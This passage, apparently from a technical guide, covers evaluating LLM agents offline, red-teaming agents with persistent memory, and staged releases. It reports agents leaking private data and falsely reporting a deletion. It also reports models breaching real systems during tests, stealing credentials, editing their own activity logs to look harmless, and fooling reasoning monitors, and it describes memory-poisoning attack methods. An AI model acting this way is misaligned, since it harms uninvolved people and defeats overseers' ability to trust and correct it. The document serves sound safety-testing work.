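Facts missing from the records can also have influenced the incumbent's actions. This hidden confounding can reverse a result. Suppose half the customers are angry, which the records don't show, and the incumbent grants credits to 80% of angry customers and 20% of calm ones. A credit raises retention from 50% to 60% among angry customers and from 80% to 90% among calm ones. In the records, retention is 66% among customers with a credit (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90) and 74% among those without one (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80). A credit that raises every customer's chance of staying by 10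 points therefore appears to lower retention by 8 points. Importance sampling with the overall credit probability of 0.5 predicts 66% retention for a candidate that always grants credits, but the true figure is 75%.

Unrecorded influences on decisions are easier to avoid with a language model than with a doctor, who may act on impressions that never reach the patient's file. A model's action depends only on its input and on chance, so a company that stores the complete input has recorded every influence except chance. In practice, logs often omit the notes that the agent retrieved from memory or the system prompt in use that day. If staff can approve or override the agent's actions, anything they know about the customer that isn't logged is also an unrecorded influence.

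### What language models add

The agent in the credit example had two options, but a language model chooses a whole text, one token at a time, and the text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the mean square of the ratio is only 1.05 per token, it is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, for a 200-token reply. One reply can therefore reduce the effective sample much more than ten credit decisions do, even if both agents would say nearly the same thing in different words.

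The incumbent's action probabilities may not be available. Many providers return only the text. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can calculate in full. Once the provider withdraws a model version, evaluators can no longer rerun it to recover its probabilities. The records may also mix several versions and prompts. With greedy decoding, the incumbent always takes the same action in a given situation, so every other action there is unsupported by the records.

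Another complication is that software between the model and its tools can change the model's commands. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a household task in which the agent wrote that it would go to the garbage can. The agent was already there, so the command was invalid, and the software replaced it with the closest valid one by word overlap, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The correct probability of the recorded action, going to the cabinet, is the total probability of all the texts that the software would have converted into it.

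Xiang and colleagues avoid probabilities by comparing meanings. They start with people's ratings of some of the old model's responses and use language models to grade the new model's responses. Then they convert all the responses into numerical vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and choose weights that make the rated responses resemble the new model's as closely as possible. In the simplest form, each new response passes its weight to the nearest rated one. The estimate is

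mean grade of the new responses + weighted mean of (human rating − grade) on the old ones.

This method had lower errors than the standard estimators in their simulations and on real evaluation tasks. Instead of the assumption about support, it assumes that the grader makes similar mistakes on texts with similar vectors. That assumption can fail in important cases. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a negation may have similar vectors but very different consequences. An example is "Your refund has been sent" and "Your refund has not been sent". The method also evaluates only single responses, so it can't show how a customer behaves afterwards.

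### Recording a few coarse decisions

A more practical approach is to ignore most of the wording and evaluate only a few decisions with a small number of options, such as which tool to use, whether to pass the customer to a person, and whether to grant a credit. The company makes each decision by random draw, keeps every option's probability above a minimum such as 0.1, and records the draw and its probability with the result. This guarantees support among the listed options, removes hidden confounding from those decisions, and still works after the model has been retired.

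It also leaves fewer factors in the product. A customer who writes 96 messages a year might raise the question of a credit only four times. With the probabilities from before, the mean squared weight is 1.36⁴, or about 3.4, so 10,000 customers still give an effective sample size of about 2,900. The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose an option that it expects to be worse. The estimate also assumes that the incumbent continues to write the messages. If the candidate has a different style as well as a different credit rule, the company can't estimate the effect of that style from the records.

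Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried this with coarse decisions on a small scale. Seven students used a health coach based on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 responses. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each response to a choice of tool (web search, code, email or none) and a choice of style (brief or detailed). The coach had not recorded the probabilities of these choices, so they were estimated afterwards with a statistical model. The estimates for style were good, with an average calibration error of 0.05, but the error for tools was 0.16. That is large because the estimated probability is the denominator of a weight. If the true probability is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.04, the weight is five times too high.

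They then compared four decision rules. Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using one scored 0.044. But this lead depends on the weights given to the parts of the score, which differed for users with high and low health literacy. Never using a tool scored higher on the unweighted measure of tool results and engagement (0.328 compared with 0.229) and slightly higher on estimated satisfaction.

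The estimates differed widely between groups of users. Always using a tool seemed to help people with high health literacy and low confidence in their abilities, and to harm those with low literacy and high confidence, whose estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. These differences are only hypotheses, because with seven users in four groups, at least one group consisted of a single person. Ozolcer and Bae's advice to report results for each group is sound, because an average can hide harm to some users. They evaluate each response separately and make no claim about long-term effects. The same kind of analysis recommended the wrong agent in the two-contact example.

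### ADWM: a simulator learned from records

Liu and colleagues avoid importance weights by training a world model, a program that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Their system, ADWM, is trained on the incumbent's recorded runs, and the candidate acts in the resulting simulation. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, generates the next observation in this compressed form. A small adapter converts that observation into input for the candidate, which chooses an action. The cycle repeats until the model predicts that the task has ended. The estimate is the average predicted score over repeated simulated runs, usually 32.

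At each step, ADWM also steers the simulation towards observations after which the candidate's later actions are likely. In one test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing this steering cut the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30. The theory behind it is weaker than Liu and colleagues state. They say their formula recovers the candidate's behaviour exactly if the model of the records is perfect. But the formula multiplies the probability of a history under the incumbent by the candidate's action probabilities without dividing by the incumbent's. If the incumbent grants a credit with probability 0.9 and the candidate with 0.5, the formula gives 0.9 for the candidate too.

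The researchers tested ADWM on WebShop, ALFWorld, HotpotQA (questions that require several searches) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). They trained the world models on 256 to 744 recorded runs, none by the candidate under test. To get agents of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each candidate's actions with random ones. They then ran every version in the real benchmark and compared the true ranking with the estimated one.

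The agents differed greatly by the standards of importance sampling. With half the actions random, the likelihood ratios of whole runs spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. The two ALFWorld rows are for different training stages of one agent, and the last row combines two HotpotQA agents.

| Comparison | Points | ADWM | 95% interval for ADWM | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted-Q | Doubly robust |
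|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| ALFWorld, first stage | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| ALFWorld, third stage | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.64 |
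| Mean | | 0.82 | | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

The average correlation was −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling and −0.07 for the direct method. ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in every comparison, but the intervals are very wide because there are only five points. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 give a correlation of at least 0.90, so a random order would reach that level about 4% of the time.

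A more serious problem is that the five versions of an agent differ only in how randomly they act, and more random agents are nearly always worse. Ranking them by their share of random actions, without using any records, gives an average correlation of about 0.93 with the published success rates in the five single-agent comparisons, compared with 0.82 for ADWM. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the standard version of fitted-Q evaluation, which scored about 0.9 everywhere because its estimate automatically falls as randomness rises, and they corrected it before the comparison. The two-agent comparison is more informative, but randomness varies there too. A company choosing between two competent agents can't use randomness to tell which is better.

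The second-best average, 0.48, also means little. Liu and colleagues attribute weighted importance sampling's high scores to ties caused by rounding tiny weights to zero. They also recorded the incumbents with greedy decoding, so the weights relied on substitute probabilities for agents that never varied their actions. Some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰ in magnitude, although the true scores were between 0 and 1.

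ADWM's estimates were far too high. In the first ALFWorld comparison, the true success rate fell from 15.3% with no random actions to zero with only random ones, while the estimate fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. The ranking in the third-stage comparison also depended on chance in the simulation. Across five random seeds, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00, and the 0.80 in the table comes from averaging the estimates across seeds before calculating the correlation. ADWM may be useful for deciding which candidates to test first, but not for predicting how many tasks an agent will complete or how many customers a company will keep.

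The most worrying result for persistent settings is that the model's prediction errors on held-out records had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of its estimates. Liu and colleagues could discover this because all four benchmarks can be reset, so they ran every candidate 64 to 128 times to measure its true result. A company that can't reset its setting could have a world model that predicts its records well but ranks its candidates badly, and not notice. The recorded runs also had at most 30 steps, in environments with fixed rules, and included nothing like a customer who loses patience over several months.

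### Before trusting an estimate

Several checks can reveal a bad estimate before anyone acts on it:

1. Try the method on a past change of agent. A company that replaced one agent with another last year can predict the second agent's results from the first one's records and compare them with what happened. The relationships should be as long as those in the new estimate.
2. Check that the weights average about 1. In the fifty-decision example, 10,000 histories would usually give an average well below 1, because the few histories with very large weights are missing.
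3. Calculate the effective sample size for each important group of customers and the share of the total weight that the largest history holds. An effective sample of 400 gives a retention rate a standard error of up to 2.5 points. If the weights fail the second check, this figure is too optimistic.
4. Use replay to find out how often the candidate chooses actions that the incumbent rarely or never took. This gives only a minimum, because replay uses the incumbent's histories.
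5. Check the recorded or reconstructed probabilities. Among decisions with a stated probability of 0.2, the incumbent should have taken the action about 20% of the time.
6. Estimate the "effect" of each decision on something that happened before it. If this month's credits appear to have caused last month's complaints, the records are missing a reason for the credits. Passing this test doesn't prove that nothing is missing.
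7. Change the clipping limit, the outcome model and the summary of the history. If reasonable choices change which agent looks better, the records don't settle the question.

The analyst should also calculate uncertainty by resampling whole customers rather than single messages. If customers share the agent's memory, even that isn't enough, because the correct weight is a product over the agent's decisions for all customers and will almost always be useless.

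A company should not base a decision on a single estimated figure if the candidate relies on actions that the incumbent never took, if the incumbent's actions depended on facts that are now lost, or if the effective sample is too small for the difference that matters. Chen and colleagues point out that clipping can stabilise the numbers but can't supply the missing information about actions the incumbent never took. A learned model doesn't remove any of these problems unless it has passed a test on a past change of similar size and length. In the retention example, the defensible result was a range from 45% to 85%, which can't show whether the candidate would keep more customers than an incumbent that keeps 70%.

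## Red-teaming agents that remember

The records behind an off-policy estimate come mostly from customers who wanted help, so they contain little evidence of how an agent reacts to someone who wants it to fail. In red-teaming, testers gather that evidence by attacking or provoking the agent to find its failures, for example by posing as its owner, planting instructions in a document it will read, or repeating a request until it gives in.

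If an agent forgets everything between attempts, a tester can attack it a thousand times and report how often the attacks succeed. Each attack on a persistent agent alters it, so repeated attempts are not independent trials. An attack can also succeed without immediate visible harm, for example if the agent stores something in March that leads it to do damage in May.

### How attacks alter their target

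In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to attack six live agents over two weeks. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat channel and memory files it could edit. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number included.

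In another case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account that revealed the secret's existence.

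Anyone who attacked Ash after that faced a different target, because Ash had no working email until its owner reinstalled the software, and its notes presumably covered the whole episode. The team also upgraded the agents' software partway through the study. Shapira and colleagues explain that they didn't aim to estimate failure rates, since one example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. That is a good reason to run such a study, but a company that wants to compare two agents or check whether a fix worked needs a rate.

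Suppose an attack on a fresh copy of an agent succeeds 10% of the time, and an attacker tries up to ten times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

An attacker makes ten attempts on an agent, and the first has a 10% chance of working. If the agent stores a warning after each refusal, and each warning halves the next attempt's chance, the probability that at least one attempt works is 0.19. If each refusal instead leaves a friendly exchange in the agent's memory that adds 5 percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the probability is 0.98. A tester who knows only that the first attack works 10% of the time can't tell which of these agents she has.

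A red-teamer can measure how much one attack affects the success of another by trying the second on fresh forks and on forks that have already faced the first. She needs about 200 forks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the second attack's success rate from 10% to 20%. With 20 kinds of attack there are 380 ordered pairs, too many to test this way. Putting the attacks in a new random order in each campaign at least prevents one kind from always coming last, and lets her check whether late attacks succeed more often than early ones.

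The attacker may also have a memory. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an automated attacker that stores its successful attacks on coding agents and uses them as examples for later ones. Memory made the attacker more effective, though the order of the test cases had little effect. That result doesn't show whether order matters for the target's memory. If the attacker keeps learning, restoring the target is not enough to make trials independent, because the attacker has more stored successes to use in attack 500 than in attack 5.

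Separate runs can also affect one another through the outside world. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and open internet access. Later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the earlier agent had also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge.

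Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 runs for one model, Claude Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent trials. The interval doesn't account for some agents building on what others had left, or for a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible to solve within the rules in a number of runs.

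### Forks, campaigns and test accounts

A tester can run each attack on a fresh fork, run one long campaign against a single agent, or attack the live system through test accounts for fictitious customers that the company controls.

| Design | Measures | Misses | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh fork for each attack | How often each attack succeeds from a known state | Pressure that builds up over many contacts | Nothing, if the fork is sealed |
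| One long campaign | Whether a patient attacker gets through, and how soon | How often the same would happen with another history or order | An altered memory |
| Test accounts in the live system | The effect of real permissions, filters and staff | Attacks too dangerous to try for real | Records, messages, alerts and perhaps shared memories |

Attacking fresh copies of an agent gives the cleanest success rates, provided the copies start with memories built up through real use. An agent with six months of customer notes has more to disclose than one with an empty memory, and more habits for an attacker to exploit. The tester also needs many different saved states, because a thousand attacks on copies of one state show only how that state responds.

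Forks that end after one exchange understate what persistence achieves. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* asked an agent called Jarvis to list recent emails, it returned six. When he asked it to check its answer, it returned all eighteen, including another message with private content. A campaign captures this sort of escalation, but produces far less information per attack. If a tester runs ten campaigns of 20 attacks each, and results within a campaign have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimated success rate is

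1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

times what it would be with independent attacks. Her 200 attacks are then worth about 42. If she runs only one campaign, she can't estimate the correlation between campaigns or the variation in their results at all.

A useful compromise is to copy the agent after every ten attacks in a campaign, try a fixed set of attacks on the copies, and then discard them. This shows whether the agent is becoming easier or harder to attack without disturbing the campaign. The tester should also save the agent's state before each attack. Successes against an already compromised agent are weak evidence about its defences, so after an attack succeeds, she can restore the last uncompromised state and look for other weaknesses.

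Unlike a copy, test accounts can show how the people and systems around the agent respond, such as whether the bank's fraud check would stop a false refund or whether a member of staff would notice it. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the human maintainer refused it. A simulated maintainer might have accepted the code or been far more suspicious than a real one.

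The possible victims also have to be fictitious. An agent that gives a real customer's address to a test account has breached that customer's privacy, even if a company employee is behind the account. Shapira and colleagues avoided most of this risk by inventing an owner for Jarvis and putting the owner's fictitious home address, bank details and medical information in the agent's mailbox for others to extract.

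Test accounts can still affect real customers if the agent uses one memory for everyone. After a tester files 50 false complaints about late parcels, the agent may store a note that such complaints are usually false, and then disbelieve the next honest customer. Giving test accounts a separate memory prevents this, but then the tester can't find out whether one customer can corrupt the agent's treatment of another. That is probably the most important thing to find out about a shared memory, so the tester should investigate it on a sealed copy of the agent and use live accounts only for attacks she has already tried there.

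### Failures that arrive later

In a delayed failure, an attacker gets hostile content into the agent's memory, and the agent acts on it in a later session. Three things have to happen. The agent has to store the content, the content has to survive until it becomes relevant, and the agent then has to act on it. If the agent stores 60% of hostile items, half of the stored items survive, and the agent acts on 40% of the survivors, the overall rate is

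0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

A single-session test can observe only the first rate. A tester who inspects the memory reports 60%, five times the true 12% rate of harm, while one who looks only for harmful actions sees none and passes the agent. The 12% rate is also for a single planted item. An attacker who plants ten has a 72% chance that at least one works, if the items don't affect one another.

The last rate means little unless the tester states how many sessions it covers. If a surviving item has a 2% chance of causing harm in each session, the chance that it causes harm at least once is 45% over 30 sessions and 87% over 100. Testers should preferably report the rate for several session counts.

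A stored item's effect on an agent depends heavily on where the agent stores it. OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, keeps an agent's operating instructions in files that the model reads at every turn, and keeps daily logs that the agent can search. When a conversation becomes too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important before compressing the rest. The agent can edit all of these files. A hostile line in the instructions is present at every decision, while one in an old log matters only if a search retrieves it. An attack that rewrites the instructions also changes the agent's policy, so test results from before the attack no longer describe the agent in use.

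Tests with ordinary facts suggest how much the survival of planted items could vary between memory systems. In AgingBench, the loss of early facts ranged from none, in a memory that keeps every exchange, to 97%, in one that keeps only the last session and a summary. If planted items lasted as long as those facts, and the other two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 24% in the first memory and 0.7% in the second. Forgetting would then protect against planted items, but it also makes the agent less useful to customers. An attacker can make an item look important, however, so it may well outlast the ordinary facts around it.

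Harmless tasks also provide some evidence about the last rate. In Mishra and Mishra's refund episodes, an agent that could see the right amount acted on it only about half the time, according to the automatic check, although it was supposed to pay. An agent might act less often on a suspicious instruction, or more often if the instruction looks like company policy.

Multiplying the three rates works only if each comes from items that passed the step before. Suppose half of the hostile items look like company rules and half look odd. The agent stores 60% of both kinds. Of the stored items, 90% of the rule-like ones survive and the agent would act on 70% of them, while both figures are 10% for the odd ones. A tester who measures average survival gets 50%. If she then writes a fresh set of both kinds into a memory and counts how many the agent acts on, she gets 40%. Her product is again 0.12,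 but the true rate is

0.6 × ½ × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.192.

The hostile items that survive in an agent's memory are mostly the ones that look like rules, and the agent is more likely to act on those. To account for this, a red-teamer can save the agent's state whenever it has actually stored a hostile item, continue many forks from each saved state, and start the final stage only from forks in which the item survived. This also saves work when failures are rare. If the rates for storage, survival and harmful action were 6%, 5% and 4%, only about one complete run in 8,300 would end in harm, but the red-teamer could measure each rate separately with a few thousand shorter runs.

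Knowing the separate rates also helps a company decide what to repair. Halving any one of them halves the overall rate. A stricter filter on what the agent stores may reject useful notes about customers, and shorter retention makes the agent forget them. Requiring confirmation before a payment lowers only the last rate, but it protects against hostile items already in memory.

### Cleaning up

Before the attack, testers should prepare for clean-up by listing everything the agent can write to: its memory and instructions, the company's databases, outside services, and places it can reach indirectly, such as a search index that copies new records. During the test, the tools or the network should record each write, because the agent's account may be wrong. Ash, for example, reported a deletion that hadn't happened. In the AISI incident, after someone publicly challenged an agent's code, the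 agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Restoring the memory is simple on a fork, since the tester can delete the whole copy. In a live system, going back to yesterday's memory would also erase what the agent has since learned about real customers, so the tester has to remove only the test material, including any summaries and stored procedures the agent made from it. She can do this if every test item has a label that is copied to anything derived from it. Without labels, she may have to rebuild the memory from the original records, leaving out the test conversations.

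To check that planted items have been deleted, the tester can give each one a unique, harmless string beforehand and later search for it in memories, indexes, logs and backups, but a summary may keep an item's meaning and drop the string. She should therefore also send the same requests to forks of the cleaned agent and to forks of an agent that never faced the attack, and compare their behaviour. If the planted effect appears in none of 300 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of such requests. Requests that differ from her test set may still trigger it.

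Checking what an agent did to an outside system requires looking at that system directly. Ash's owner found the supposedly deleted email by looking at the provider's website. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The company also has to keep test material out of its production data. Suppose 10,000 real contacts include 1,000 complaints, and a red team adds 500 contacts that are all complaints. The apparent complaint rate rises from 10% to 14.3%. Anyone who used these records for off-policy evaluation or to train the next model would be treating the attackers as customers. A permanent mark on each test account lets everyone exclude its records, while the security team keeps them in a separate store as evidence.

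### When tests reached real systems

In 2026 several organisations discovered that their tests had affected people and companies who had no part in them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Digital Trends reports that the models also broke into four other organisations, and that OpenAI later revealed that, in a separate case, a model attacked a real website after an outside lab mistakenly gave it internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that, in the Hugging Face case, an agent entered one outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

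The disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. The table lists Anthropic's findings and the AISI incident.

| Test | What was affected | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Outside organisations' systems | About seven months |
| Anthropic, from April | Live systems of three organisations | Over three months for the earliest runs, or slightly less |
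| Anthropic, 18 July | A police website for tips about unsolved murders | Police learned of it 81 days later |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | GitHub, an open-source project and people connected with it | At most three days |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the cases that began in April. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests had left access on. At one organisation, the model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a harmful software package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third,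 the model broke into a company's web application. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic found the January incident in a set of transcripts that its first scan had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other incidents as severe, according to its September report. The earlier review of 141,006 runs had given an incomplete count because it covered only the runs that Anthropic's search had identified as possibly having internet access.

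AISI discovered its incident when its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. Anthropic found its earlier incidents only when it went back through old transcripts. General network monitoring may be less precise than reviewing what an agent wrote, but in this comparison it detected the problem months sooner.

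The false police tip came from a test that involved no attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

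Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a murder. After Anthropic notified the police in October, they found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. An ordinary test of web skills can therefore leave traces as troubling as those of a red-team exercise, and a company that restricts only its red-team exercises will miss them.

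The testers changed their procedures in similar ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in cyber evaluations, after which the company and its partners had to follow new rules. Before every evaluation, they must verify that the environment is sealed. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, state in the prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor each run so that they can stop it if the model goes beyond its scope. AISI is also introducing live monitoring and now requires a positive reason for internet access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases.

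### Realism against containment

A realistic test is harder for a model to recognise, and it gives the model the tools that a real attacker has. Without those tools, the model may look less dangerous than it is. AISI allowed internet access for realism and so that agents could download the tools they needed. But the people on the other end of those connections had not agreed to take part, and a tester can't know in advance how far an unfamiliar model will go.

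Realistic simulations also create a risk, because a model that has been told a realistic test is simulated has little reason to act differently if it reaches a real system. Anthropic's July report made roughly this point in the models' defence. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the faulty set-up was more to blame than the models' tendencies.

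The September report was harsher, partly because of experiments with forks, in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted almost the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single results from the same run without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The history had evidently affected how the model interpreted new evidence, and a test that starts every attack from a blank history could not have revealed this.

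Another model in those incidents stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the new branches, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a sealed simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The comparison suggests an improvement, but it can't show what the newer models would do if they wrongly believed that a real system was simulated, and testing that directly would require a real target.

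A tester can put her own website or mail server on the real internet as the target, instead of a stranger's, and allow connections only to that. She can supply tools from a local copy instead of opening the whole network. For a support agent, she can use real-looking messages, a copied order database and a simulated bank. Such material seems to provide much of the realism that a model responds to, since GPT-5.2 rarely took OpenAI's replayed conversations for tests, although nothing in them could reach a customer. Long runs with many simulated tools may be harder to make convincing, but that is a reason to improve the simulations before considering live access.

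Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of factual claims ("you have no internet access"). A model that finds a connection after being told there is none has reason to doubt everything else it was told. An instruction also applies whether or not the target is real. An agent that attacks whenever it is 99% sure it is in a simulation would attack about ten real systems in a thousand such runs, if its confidence is accurate.

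Monitors also need to work independently of the model's beliefs. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, they treated the environment as simulated. A rule that blocks every connection outside an approved list applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

An agent that remembers can keep a false belief about its surroundings after the test ends. If it hears during red-teaming that the customers are invented and the payments aren't real, it may store this as a fact and later retrieve it while handling a real refund. During clean-up, testers should search for such notes as carefully as for the hostile content they planted, and never put an agent back into service with the memory it had during a simulated attack.

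## Limited release, stopping rules and undoing harm

A candidate that has passed shadow deployment and red-teaming on copies has still never dealt with a real customer. In a limited release, the company first lets it act for a small share of customers. For ordinary software, engineers call this a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes assigning users at random to the current version or the new one, and blocking the new version if it does significantly worse.

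A limited release shows how often the candidate causes harm that the company can notice in time. The result holds for everyone else only if later customers resemble the first ones and the harm appears while few people are exposed. With ordinary software, harm usually appears early enough, because an app that can't start a film fails within seconds, and reinstalling the old version fixes the problem. But a support agent can promise a refund in March that the company fails to pay in May, and withdrawing the agent doesn't cancel the promise.

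### Choosing customers, actions and limits

Suppose a company with 100,000 customers starts by giving 1% of them to the candidate. The tester should assign whole customers, not single conversations, so that one agent is responsible for everything that happens with each customer from then on. Choosing customers at random keeps the two groups comparable. She may leave out customers for whom a mistake would be hard to repair, such as those in a legal dispute, but then the release provides no evidence about them. As in shadow deployment, the candidate needs its own memory, because what it writes to a shared one could affect the other 99% of customers.

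Next she decides what the candidate may do without a person's approval and which signs of harm to watch, such as wrong payments, complaints and reopened cases. She should measure these from the payment system and the database, not from the agent's own reports. For each sign, she writes down in advance the level that will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. One serious harm, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, is enough to stop the release and investigate. Minor harms that the incumbent also causes need a statistical stopping rule. Before the first customer arrives, she rehearses switching back to the incumbent on a copy of the system.

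If all goes well, the company widens the release in stages, adding customers or permissions at each stage. It's better to add only one at a time, because if complaints rise after the company adds both, either could be the cause.

### Permissions and reversibility

Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, point out that an agent that drafts emails for review carries different risks from one that sends them, though both might get the same benchmark score. Before a release, nobody knows how often the candidate agent will fail with real customers, but the company can limit the harm from each failure by first allowing only actions that the company can undo.

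*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses this idea to divide actions into five classes. The examples in the table are invented customer support cases.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Default permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since nothing changed | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen | Editing an internal note | Act, then notify |
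| R2 | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Reserving a replacement | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Blocking a customer's account | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recover it | Disclosing a private address | Never act alone |

A company can't apply these defaults mechanically to a support agent. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended message to an outsider in R4, because nobody can make the reader forget it, so a person would have to approve each reply. They acknowledge that reversibility doesn't replace a judgment of severity. A sensible company would authorise ordinary replies in advance and hold back those that promise money or contain personal data.

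Requiring approval also interrupts harmless work. The researchers applied one version of their rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. The classes are also debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 draft ratings with AI assistance, the resulting ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were stricter in 67.

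Some disagreement is unavoidable because reversibility depends on the set-up as well as the action. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a richer editor was lost in all three. A company should therefore test on its own systems whether it can undo an action.

When a person checks every refund, the limited release tests the agent and the reviewer together, so a month without wrong payments is little evidence of how the agent would perform alone. The tester can recover some of this information by recording the refunds that staff reject. If staff reject 10 of 500 proposed refunds, and all their decisions are correct, the agent acting alone would have made about 2% of those payments wrongly.

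### What a clean release proves

Suppose 300 customers have used the candidate, independently of one another, and none has suffered serious harm. The 3/n limit for failures that never appear in a replay applies here too, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below about 1%. (If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 customers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) That limit still allows up to about 1,000 cases among the company's 100,000 customers. A clean record also doesn't show that the rate is far below the limit. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no harm among the first 300 customers, and the full release would then harm about 100 people.

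To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company would need to see no harm among about 30,000 customers, which is nearly a third of the total and too many for a small release. Small releases can rule out frequent harm, but for rare harm the company has to rely on permissions and its ability to repair damage.

The 1% limit is too low in two common situations. If the company notices only half of all serious harms, the limit doubles to 2%. If the 300 customers are employees of 30 firms, ten at each, and either all ten are harmed or none are, the effective sample is 30 and the limit is about 10%. Customers who share the agent's memory may be even less independent.

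Restarting the count after a failure can also mislead. Suppose a candidate harms 1% of customers, and after each case the company makes a repair that doesn't work and starts again from zero. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 300 customers in a row without harming any, so the candidate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The company should report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

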